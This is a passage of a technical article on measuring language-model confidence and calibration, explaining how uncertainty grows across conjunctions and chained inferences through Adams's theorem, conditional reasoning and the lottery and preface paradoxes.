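# Calibration of language-model confidence in conjunctions and chained inferences

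## Confidence, calibration and coherence

Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's *confidence* in a statement is the probability that the model assigns, or that a user takes it to assign, to the statement being true. Most tests measure confidence in one statement at a time, but most longer answers combine several statements, and the combination can deserve much less confidence than each statement does alone.

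Suppose a model makes ten claims, gives each a confidence of 0.95, and draws a conclusion that requires all ten to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 0.50, when at most one claim is false at a time, to 0.95, when the claims are either all true or all false. A reader who assigns 0.95 to the conclusion may therefore be far too confident, even if the model's confidence in each claim is accurate.

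### Confidence in a statement and confidence in an answer

"Confidence" can mean either the probability that a given statement is true or the probability that the model's own answer to a question will be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew a similar distinction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked models for the probability that a proposed answer is correct, which they treat as a question about the world. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question without seeing a proposed answer, which they treat as a question about the model.

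A model's confidence that it can settle a conjecture is different from its confidence that the conjecture is true. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of proving or disproving, and assign each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model then attempted the other 87. Its forecasts had some power to rank the problems, since a solved problem had about a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than an unsolved one, compared with 50% for guessing. But because either a proof or a disproof counted as success, the model could be fairly sure of settling a conjecture without leaning either way on whether it was true.

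A model's confidence in its final answer can properly exceed its confidence in all the steps taken together, because a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. The distinction hardly matters for a simple question. If the model answers "Vienna" when asked for the capital of Austria, then "my answer is right" and "Vienna is the capital of Austria" are either both true or both false. But suppose the model is asked on which continent a certain novelist was born, and it wrongly places her birth in Portugal instead of Spain. It will still answer "Europe", and a grader who looks only at the final answer will mark it right, even though the conjunction "she was born in Portugal, and Portugal is in Europe" is false. A tester who confuses confidence in the answer with confidence in the conjunction will report an inconsistency where there is none.

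Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, deal with this by defining a correct answer to a two-step question as one that gets both steps right. The rules of probability then apply exactly. However, on the full question they measure confidence in the final answer, which can be right even if the first step is wrong.

### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

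The probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer is not a reliable measure of its confidence in the claim, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, the model can assign a low probability to each phrasing, so the figure reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. Researchers mostly measure confidence in one of three other ways.

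*Stated confidence* is the probability a model writes when asked for it. The method works with any model that replies in text, including commercial models whose vendors withhold internal probabilities. It assumes that the model can accurately assess its own uncertainty and express it as a sensible number. The stated numbers often cluster. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all the confidences stated by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on four-option questions were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. When confidences cluster near 0 or 1, which is called saturation, they do little to distinguish safer claims from riskier ones.

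*True-token confidence* comes from a follow-up question. The tester shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

This requires access to token probabilities (a token is a word or piece of a word), and it assumes that the one-word verdict reflects what the model has learned about the question. But the verdict also depends on who appears to have written the answer, which has no bearing on whether the answer is true. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. The probability of "True" was on average about 16 percentage points higher when the answer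 appeared as the model's own. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, it shifted by about 18 points.

*Sampled confidence* is calculated from repeated answers, without asking the model to assess itself. The tester asks the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the output, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share of runs that agree with a given answer. If 12 of 16 runs agree, the sampled confidence is 0.75. Using this share as confidence assumes that the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the world. Matta and colleagues point out that this does not follow from the definition of either. A model that repeats one popular misconception in all 16 runs gets a sampled confidence of 1. The wording of the question also affects the result. In the main experiment by Matta and colleagues, two phrasings of the same question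 gave sampled confidences that differed by 0.16 on average.

### Calibration and its measures

Confidences are *calibrated* when, for every value p that occurs, a fraction p of the statements given confidence p are true. Of the statements given confidence 0.9, nine in ten should be true. The following made-up example has ten statements, five given confidence 0.9 and five given 0.3.

| Confidence | Statements | True | Share true | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
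|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 too high | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 too low | 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.25 |

A *reliability diagram* plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true statements on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The group at 0.9 lies below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the group at 0.3 lies above it.

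*Binned calibration error*, which the literature usually calls expected calibration error or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. The tester sorts the statements into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and share true in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of statements in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

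With the two groups in separate bins, the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the tester had put all ten statements into one bin, mean confidence and the share true would both have been 0.6, and the error would have been 0. This is an extreme case, but the choice of bins does affect published figures. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins holding equal numbers of predictions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, and Matta and colleagues use twenty bins and square the gaps before averaging. Calibration errors from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Small bins are also unreliable, because a forecaster who is right nine times in ten will still miss at least one of five statements 41% of the time.

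The *Brier score* does not use bins. It is the squared difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over the statements. Lower is better. In the example it is (0.85 + 1.25) / 10 = 0.21. The score is also *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability it holds. As Lin and colleagues note, a perfect score of zero requires more than calibration. If the forecaster had said 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, it would have been perfectly calibrated on these ten statements but would still have scored 0.20, because each group contains both true and false statements.

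Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Six of the ten statements are true, so a forecaster who says 0.6 every time has a binned calibration error of zero. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in a footnote, in which a system guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. Matta and colleagues make the general point that a constant forecast equal to overall accuracy is always perfectly calibrated. Such a forecast does not help anyone decide which of the ten statements to check. The Brier score partly reflects this flaw, since the constant forecast scores 0.24, worse than the 0.21 of the miscalibrated forecaster in the table.

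Calibration depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. Suppose the first five statements are about geography and the other five about chemistry. The constant 0.6 is then 0.2 too low for geography and 0.2 too high for chemistry, so it is calibrated only for someone who asks about both equally often. Matta and colleagues make the same point using the subset of questions that a model gets wrong, on which any confidence above zero is too high. That subset is a somewhat unfair test, since nobody can pick it out without knowing the outcomes. Questions can be split by topic or difficulty without knowing the outcomes, and the mix of topics and difficulty is the kind of thing that changes when a model goes from the benchmark into use.

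### How well calibrated models are on single claims

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were lettered and the model answered with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt calibration. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own arithmetic, and these stated confidences remained moderately calibrated on new types of problem.

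Those were mostly models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after it and measured an average rise in binned calibration error of about 13 percentage points. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had offered a partial remedy, which was asking the model to state its confidence. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.07, against 0.14 for confidence estimated by sampling. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the error for stated confidence was still 0.39.

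*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, none newer than 2025. The models' stated confidence was informative but too high on average, with a mean of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Calibration depended strongly on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on logic puzzles. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, the models put their chance of success at 34% on average, but they were right less than 10% of the time.

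ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 private questions, a quarter of them unanswerable by design. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, which is what a forecaster would get by picking among four options at random and always saying 25%.

Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident on all four types of question in that test. Its calibration looks very different on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder set of expert questions. A wiki article on the benchmark reproduces Scale AI figures, dated February 2026, that give the model an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46%. The two other high-scoring models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, had calibration errors of 50% and 49%. These figures are second-hand, and some of the benchmark's official answers are probably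 wrong, which would make models look more overconfident than they are. But the contrast is too large for wrong answers alone to explain, so the calibration of Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to interpret without specifying the set of questions.

There is less evidence for models from mid-2026. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several of them a short chart-reading quiz, with 102 answers per model. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 98%, and 97% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its stated confidence averaged 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 98%, but only 84% of its answers were right. GPT-5.6 Sol's averages would have matched just as closely if it had stated 98% for every answer. In a separate test on financial documents, the same model's accuracy fell from 100% on questions that needed two linked look-ups to 67% on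 those that needed five. These figures are based on only 24 and 21 answers, but a confidence level learned on the shorter questions would be much too high for the longer ones.

The ranking of the three readings is also unsettled. Matta and colleagues asked an open reasoning model from the Qwen family 1,500 factual questions and found the reverse of the 2023 ordering. The calibration error was 0.25 for sampled confidence, 0.70 for true-token confidence and 0.78 for stated confidence.

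### Coherence

Calibration compares confidences with the facts, while *coherence* concerns how confidences fit with one another. A set of confidences is coherent when a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Two claims, A and B, allow four cases: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true. The confidences are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be divided among these cases so that each confidence equals the weight of the cases in which its statement is true. This definition implies three rules.

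- **Negation:** P(not-A) = 1 − P(A).
- **Conjunction:** P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. Since P(B|A) is at most 1, a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.
- **Entailment:** if B is true in every case in which A is true, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

The negation rule extends to questions with more than two possible answers, where the confidences in all the rival answers must sum to 1. A model that gives 0.9 to one answer and 0.8 to a competing one breaks this rule. Matta and colleagues add that a model's confidences must be coherent even across separate conversations, because rain tomorrow and rain with cold tomorrow are events in the same world.

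A coherence violation, such as those reported in several current models, may occur because the model has no coherent probabilities to report or because the method of reading them distorts them. Passing a coherence test can also be misleading. A model that assigns 1.0 to every claim satisfies the conjunction rule trivially, because 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0.

Neither calibration nor coherence implies the other. The earlier forecaster, which gives 0.6 to all ten statements, six of them true, would still be perfectly calibrated on the set if two of the statements were "the bridge opened before 1900" and "the bridge did not open before 1900". But it would have given 0.6 to both a statement and its negation, which no probability distribution allows.

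Confidences can also be coherent but poorly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 to each of ten claims and 0.1 to each negation, and treats the claims as independent, so that it assigns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to every conjunction of two. These confidences are coherent because ten independent coins, each with a 0.9 chance of landing heads, would have exactly these probabilities. If only five of the ten claims are true, the model's confidence in single claims is too high by 0.4 on average. Both claims are true in only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, or 22%, so its confidence in conjunctions is too high by almost 0.6 on average, even though the multiplication is correct.

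## How much confidence premises pass to a conclusion

The probabilities of two claims limit, but do not determine, the probability that both are true. If a model is 0.9 confident in one claim and 0.8 confident in another, its confidence that both are true is coherent only if it lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Similar limits apply to any conclusion that follows from several uncertain premises.

### Limits on a conjunction

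The upper limit is the probability of the least probable claim, since a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the lower limit with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, that lie lengthwise in it. The box stands for all the possibilities, each match for the possibilities in which one claim is true, and the overlap for those in which both are true. The matches' lengths add up to 1.7, so they fit only if they overlap by at least 0.7.

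With more than two claims, it is easier to work with *uncertainty*, which is one minus probability and which the formulas below write as u. A conjunction is false when at least one of its claims is false. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the separate uncertainties, because the sum counts a case twice if two claims are false in it, three times if three are, and so on. Therefore

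u(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

In terms of probabilities, the two limits are

max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ min(P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ))

Some probability distribution reaches each limit, so narrowing the range requires knowing more than the separate probabilities. The table shows how the range grows when every claim has a probability of 0.95.

| Number of claims | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
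|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.903 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |

If two claims each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that both are true hardly depends on how they are related. But if there are twenty such claims, we can conclude from their separate probabilities only that the conjunction is no more probable than 0.95. *Degradation in Probability Logic* discusses this loss of precision as the number of premises grows, and calls it "degradation".

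### Adams's theorem

An argument is *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied valid arguments whose premises are only probable. His central result is that the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

The proof needs only one more step. If the premises A₁, …, Aₙ entail the conclusion C, then so does their conjunction. By the entailment rule, C is at least as probable as the conjunction, and so

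u(C) ≤ u(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

Edgington credits Adams as the first to recognise the importance of this result. Patrick Suppes had established it by 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

In Edgington's example, a student reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. The student then meets Bright, who says he is not lecturing today, so the student concludes that Dullard is. If the student gives each premise a probability of at least 0.99, he must give the conclusion at least 0.98.

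The theorem covers any argument in which true premises rule out a false conclusion, whether or not the argument has a recognised logical form. In another of Edgington's examples, someone who thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the predictions are that Mary will beat John at tennis and that John will beat Sue, the theorem doesn't apply to a match between Mary and Sue, because Mary could lose it even if both predictions are right. Before applying the theorem to a model's answer, one therefore has to check that the conclusion follows from the premises. If it follows only with the help of an unstated premise, the sum must also include that premise's uncertainty.

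With too many uncertain premises, a conclusion is no longer guaranteed a probability above zero. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, capped at 1, whenever the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. If each premise has uncertainty ε, the conclusion of such an argument is guaranteed a probability above zero only when there are fewer than 1/ε premises. If each premise has probability 0.95, that means fewer than twenty. In the lottery paradox, each of a million premises saying "this ticket will not win" is nearly certain, but the conclusion that no ticket will win is false.

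The number of premises matters only because it affects the probability of their conjunction. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper from the late 1980s, Kyburg points out that a conclusion reached in one step from a single premise normally has an advantage over one that needs many steps and premises. The advantage disappears if the single premise is no more acceptable than the conjunction of the many premises.

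### Conclusions that could be true for other reasons

Adams's theorem gives a minimum for the conclusion, and the true figure can be much higher. The full probability of a conclusion C that follows from a set of premises is

P(C) = P(all premises true) + P(C true, but at least one premise false)

Suppose a model concludes that a restaurant is closed tonight because today is Monday and the restaurant closes on Mondays. If the two premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that both are true is their product, 0.9025. But the restaurant could also be closed for a holiday or a private party. If it is closed in a third of the cases in which at least one premise is false, the probability of the conclusion is 0.9025 + 0.0975/3, or 0.935. Using the product as the probability of the conclusion would therefore underestimate it by about 0.03. The error is larger if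 the premises are less probable or if the conclusion is more likely to be true even when a premise is false.

A tester may want an upper limit for the conclusion's probability as well as a lower one, and may know the premises' probabilities only to within a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Theodore Hailperin and Nils Nilsson showed how to find the best possible limits in both situations. Their method treats the probability of each possible combination of true and false statements as an unknown, then finds the smallest and largest probabilities of the conclusion that fit those of the premises. Standard linear programming software can do this when there are few statements, but the number of combinations can double with each added statement, so the calculation soon becomes impractical.

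### Premises that an argument can partly do without

Some arguments need only some of their premises to be true, and summing the premises' uncertainties then overstates the uncertainty of the conclusion. Suppose a model makes four claims about a museum: it is in Vienna, it opens on Saturdays, it opens on Sundays, and it has a café. The conclusion is that the museum is in Vienna and opens on at least one day of the weekend. The claims' uncertainties are, in order, 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, taken from an abstract version of this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They sum to 9/11, so Adams's theorem guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least 2/11. But the café is irrelevant to the conclusion, and without it the sum falls to 5/11.

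Adams and Levine improve on this by giving each premise a weight. They call a set of premises *essential* if the conclusion does not follow without them, and *minimal* if no smaller part of the set is also essential. "It is in Vienna" is a minimal essential set by itself. The two claims about opening days form another, because the conclusion survives the loss of either one but not of both. The weight of a premise is 1/c, where c is the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it. A premise that belongs to no such set has weight 0. The uncertainty of the conclusion is then at most the weighted sum:

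u(C) ≤ u(A₁)/c₁ + … + u(Aₙ)/cₙ

For the museum, this gives 1/11 + ½ × 2/11 + ½ × 2/11 + 0 = 3/11, so the conclusion's probability is at least 8/11.

The refinement is especially useful for conclusions that still follow when a few premises are false. Suppose a conclusion requires only nine of ten claims to be true, and each claim has probability 0.95. The argument fails only if at least two claims are false, so each claim has weight ½. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore at most ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, and its probability is at least 0.75, compared with a lower bound of 0.50 without the refinement. If the errors are independent, the probability is 0.914.

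Adams and Levine give a larger example, in which a telephone survey produces 1,000 statements of the form "this person is a Democrat", each with uncertainty 0.02. The uncertainties add up to 20, so the probability that every statement is true could be as low as zero. But the conclusion that more than 900 of the people are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

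Confidence in such conclusions usually rests on an assumption of independence as well as on logic. If three claims each have an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion that at least two are true can have an uncertainty as high as 0.15, but this falls to 0.028 if the claims are independent. The difference is greater in another of Adams and Levine's examples, which compares ten items in pairs. Each of the 45 premises states that two items are identical and has an uncertainty of 0.1. The conclusion that all ten items are identical can have an uncertainty as high as 0.5, even though intuitively the many comparisons should support one another. On one plausible model with independent errors, its uncertainty would be at most 0.02 even if each comparison were only two-thirds reliable. Adams and Levine call such inferences "deceptively deductive".

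If a language model made all 45 comparisons, assuming they were independent would be risky. A model that misreads one supplier's name on ten invoices might repeat the mistake in every comparison involving that name, and the extra comparisons would then add little support.

Adams and Levine suggest checking the premises with the largest weights most carefully. In the museum example, the location deserves more attention than either opening day. They add that checking one premise can change the probabilities of others, so the weights may need to be recalculated after each check.

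### How dependence changes the result

If 100 answers each contain ten claims, and each of the ten claims is true in 95 of the answers, there are 50 false claims in total. The number of error-free answers depends on how the false claims are distributed among the answers.

| Pattern of errors | Answers with no false claim | Probability that all ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| All together: five answers have ten false claims each | 95 | 0.95 |
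| Independent | about 60 | 0.599 |
| Never together: 50 answers have one false claim each | 50 | 0.50 |

A reliability diagram for single claims would show 95% accuracy at 95% confidence in all three cases, so good calibration on single claims does not show which case applies.

Errors tend to occur together when claims have a common source. If a model takes ten facts about a company from a document that is about a different company with the same name, most of the facts will be wrong at once. Errors also cluster when some topics are harder than others. Suppose each answer makes ten claims, and half of the answers are on easy topics, where each claim is true with probability 0.99, and half are on hard topics, where the probability is 0.91. Even if the errors within each answer are independent, all ten claims are true in about 65% of answers, compared with 60% if every claim had a probability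 of 0.95. The 65% is an average of about 90% for easy topics and 39% for hard ones.

It is less common for two premises never to be false together, but their logical form sometimes guarantees it. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the premises "p or q" and "not-p or q", with probabilities 6/7 and 5/7. If p is "Ann signed the contract" and q is "Ben signed the contract", the premises are "Ann or Ben signed" and "Ann did not sign or Ben did". The first is false only if Ann did not sign, and the second only if she did, so they cannot both be false. The probability that both are true is therefore exactly 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 4/7, or about 0.571. The conclusion that Ben signed has the same probability, because it is true exactly when both premises are. Multiplying the premises' probabilities would give about 0.612, which is too high.

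Adams and Levine observe that the worst cases in their theorems require extreme dependence, whereas people usually think of premises as separately acquired pieces of information. This is a reason not to treat the minimum as a forecast, but it doesn't justify assuming independence for a language model, since all the claims in an answer come from the same model and often from the same context.

The exact formula for a conjunction takes dependence into account by multiplying conditional probabilities:

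P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂) × …

If ten claims each have a probability of 0.95 alone, but each claim after the first has a probability of 0.99 when all the earlier ones are true, their conjunction has a probability of 0.95 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.87. When the truth of the earlier claims never makes the next one less probable, every factor is at least as large as the claim's separate probability, so the product of the separate probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of the conjunction.

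### Modus ponens with uncertain premises

*Modus ponens* is the argument from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". How much confidence the premises pass to "B" depends on what the probability of "if A then B" means. It can be the probability of the material conditional, "not-A or B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. It can also be the conditional probability P(B|A), which covers only the cases in which A is true.

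Suppose A is "the parcel was posted on Monday" and B is "the parcel arrives by Friday", and imagine 100 parcels, of which 90 were posted on Monday. If the material conditional "if A, then B" has a probability of 0.9, then 10 parcels were posted on Monday and arrive late, and the other 80 posted on Monday arrive by Friday. Any number of the 10 parcels posted on other days may also arrive by Friday, so P(B) is between 0.80 and 0.90. Adams's theorem gives the same minimum, since the premises' uncertainties add up to 0.2.

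If instead P(B|A) is 0.9, then nine-tenths of the 90 parcels posted on Monday arrive by Friday, which is 81. With the 10 unknown parcels, the total is between 81 and 91, and P(B) is between 0.81 and 0.91. In general,

P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A) × P(B|A) + 1 − P(A)

The two readings give similar results here because A is probable. When A is improbable, they can give very different results. Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, imagines a telegram in which John writes that he will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane and that, if he does not, he will arrive on the 2 o'clock plane. The conditional "if John is not on the 10 o'clock plane, he will be on the 11 o'clock one" is very probable as a material conditional, because it means "John will arrive at 10 or at 11" and he will probably arrive at 10. But the conditional probability is close to zero. Adams prefers the conditional probability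 because it matches how people bet. A bet on "if A then B" is called off if A is false, so the chance that A is false does not improve the bet.

Conditional probabilities also give a better guarantee when an argument uses modus ponens several times. Suppose a model gives A₁ a probability of 0.95, then takes 19 steps, giving each new statement a probability of 0.95 conditional on the one before it. Each step multiplies the guaranteed minimum by 0.95, so the last statement has a probability of at least 0.95²⁰, or 0.358, even if the statements are not independent. If the same figures were probabilities of material conditionals, the uncertainties of the 20 premises would add up to 1 and the guaranteed minimum would be 0. The 0.358 minimum applies only to the last statement, and the probability that all the statements are true can be lower.

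### When chained conditionals fail

It seems natural to argue from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C". With material conditionals this is valid, but with conditional probabilities it can fail completely. Adams gives this example, set before an election between Smith and Brown:

- If Smith dies before the election, Brown will win.
- If Brown wins, Smith will retire to private life.
- Therefore, if Smith dies before the election, he will retire to private life.

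Some illustrative numbers show how bad the failure can be. Suppose that Brown wins in 200 out of 1,000 possible cases. In 2 of these Smith has died, and in the other 198 he retires. Smith never dies without Brown winning. With A for Smith's death, B for Brown's victory and C for Smith's retirement, P(B) is 0.2, P(A) is 0.002, and

P(B|A) = 2/2 = 1

P(C|B) = 198/200 = 0.99

P(C|A) = 0/2 = 0

Both premises are nearly certain, but the conclusion has no chance of being true. The second premise holds in nearly all cases where Brown wins, and the few exceptions are exactly those in which Smith has died. Treating the conditionals as material would hide the problem, because the conclusion would then be "Smith does not die, or he retires", which has a probability of 0.998 only because Smith is unlikely to die.

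The argument works if the second premise still holds when A is true. One of the rules that Adams shows to be reliable goes from "if A then B" and "if A and B then C" to "if A then C". In numbers,

P(C|A) ≥ P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

If both factors on the right are 0.9, P(C|A) is at least 0.81. In the election example, P(C|A and B) is 0, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0. If A makes no difference to C once B is known, P(C|B) can replace P(C|A and B) in the formula because the two are equal.

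Sometimes P(C|A and B) is unavailable, but a tester knows how much of B is made up of cases in which A is also true. In the worst case, all the exceptions to "if B then C" fall within A, which gives

P(C|A and B) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(C|B)) / P(A|B)

If Smith were dead in half of the cases in which Brown wins, P(C|B) = 0.99 would ensure that P(C|A and B) was at least 0.98. In the example he is dead in only 1% of those cases, so P(C|A and B) could be as low as 0. Chaining is therefore most dangerous when it starts from a rare condition, such as an unusual side effect or an exception to a legal rule.

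Other familiar steps fail in a similar way. Adams considers the inference from "if it rains, the game will be played" to "if the game is not played, it will not have rained". Suppose it rains on 10 days out of 100, and the game is played on 9 of the rainy days and all of the dry ones. The premise has a probability of 0.9, but the only day without a game is rainy, so the conclusion has a probability of 0.

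According to Adams, these failures occur when learning that the "if" part of the conclusion is true would force someone to withdraw a premise. Anyone who learned that Smith had died would no longer say that Smith would retire if Brown won. One practical check is to suppose that A is true and reassess how probable each premise is. The check is unnecessary if the final conclusion is not a conditional. Adams proves that the material reading is safe for such conclusions, meaning that sufficiently probable premises always make the conclusion probable.

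Buntine (1991), in *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning*, extends the sum of uncertainties to rules of the form "if A then B" whose conditional probability is at least 1 − ε. If a conditional conclusion follows from a set of such rules by reliable steps, its error is at most the sum of the rules' errors. Buntine recommends tracking this total along a chain of reasoning and considers a version of the system without the numbers potentially unsafe.

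### How small calibration errors grow

The calculations so far assume that the premises' probabilities are accurate. If a model is slightly overconfident about each premise, it can be much more overconfident about their conjunction. The table compares the probability that several independent claims are all true if each has a probability of 0.95, as the model estimates, with the probability if only 92% of such claims are true.

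| Number of claims | Claimed probability | Actual probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.920 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.846 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.659 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.434 | 0.164 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.189 | 0.170 |

An error of 0.03 would look small on a reliability diagram, but it becomes an error of more than 0.16 for ten claims. The gap is largest at about 15 claims and then shrinks only because both probabilities approach zero. The ratio between them keeps growing, and by 20 claims the claimed probability is almost twice the actual one.

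How much the gap grows depends on whether the errors occur together. If the ten claims are always true or false together, the gap stays at 0.03. If at most one can be false at a time, the claimed probability that all ten are true is 0.50 and the actual probability is 0.20, a gap ten times as large as for a single claim. Uncertainty about dependence and uncertainty about calibration therefore make each other worse.

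The gap between confidence and accuracy is often more than 0.03. Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. At those rates, a conjunction of ten independent claims would have a claimed probability of 0.28 and an actual probability of 0.09.

### What to report

A tester who has to put a figure on a conclusion can proceed in four steps.

1. List the premises, including any that the answer leaves unstated, and check that the conclusion follows from them. Remove those that the conclusion does not need. If the argument contains chained conditionals and ends in a conditional, check that each link still holds when the starting condition is true.
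2. Replace the model's confidences with the accuracy measured on similar claims, if such measurements exist. If they give only a range, use the low ends to calculate the minimum for the conjunction and the high ends for the maximum. Ten claims with probabilities between 0.92 and 0.97 have a conjunction between 0.20 and 0.97.
3. Decide what is known about dependence and combine the premises accordingly, as in the table below.
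4. If the conclusion could be true even though a premise is false, either estimate how often that happens and add it, or report the figure for the conjunction as a minimum.

The table gives the figures for ten claims with an accurate probability of 0.95 each.

| Knowledge of dependence | Figure to report for the conjunction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| The truth of earlier claims never makes a later one less probable | 0.60 to 0.95 |
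| A guess that errors are independent | 0.60, with the assumption stated and the range of 0.50 to 0.95 beside it |
| Measured: each later claim has a probability of 0.99 if the earlier ones are true | 0.87 |

The probability that all ten claims are true lies between 0.50 and 0.95. If the decision would be the same anywhere in that range, the tester does not need to know more about dependence. For example, a tester who acts on any conclusion with a probability above 0.4 can act on all ten claims without further study. If the threshold is 0.8, the probability could be above or below it, so the tester needs data on how often the claims are wrong together.

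## Deciding what to assert when many claims are each probable

Probability comes in degrees, but a model that writes an answer either makes a claim or leaves it out. The simplest policy is to make every claim whose probability reaches a fixed level, called the *acceptance threshold*. To accept a claim, in the sense used here, is to treat it as true and rely on it as a premise. The policy conflicts with two other rules that seem just as reasonable. The three rules are:

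1. Accept every statement whose probability is at least the threshold.
2. Accept the conjunction of any statements that you accept.
3. Do not accept a contradiction.

Two paradoxes from the 1960s show that nobody can always follow all three.

### The lottery paradox

Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2022) presents it with a raffle of 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins. With a threshold of 0.95, the argument is as follows.

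- "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.99, and so does the same statement about every other ticket. Rule 1 therefore requires accepting all 100 statements.
- Rule 2 then requires accepting their conjunction, "every ticket will lose".
- "One ticket will win" is certain, so rule 1 requires accepting it too.
- By rule 2 again, one must accept that every ticket will lose and that one will win. Rule 3 forbids this.

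Raising the threshold does not remove the paradox, because a lottery with 1/ε tickets recreates it for a threshold of 1 − ε, as Kyburg explains in *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013, but written in the 1990s). Rule 2 also fails well before it produces a contradiction. In the 100-ticket lottery, the probability that k particular tickets all lose is (100 − k)/100, which is 0.95 for five tickets and 0.94 for six. Anyone who follows rule 2 therefore accepts a statement below the threshold once they combine the claims about six tickets.

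### The preface paradox

David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. In it, an author has good reason to believe each claim in their book, yet writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and the threshold is again 0.95.

- Rule 1 requires the author to accept each of the 300 claims.
- Rule 2 requires the author to accept that all 300 are true.
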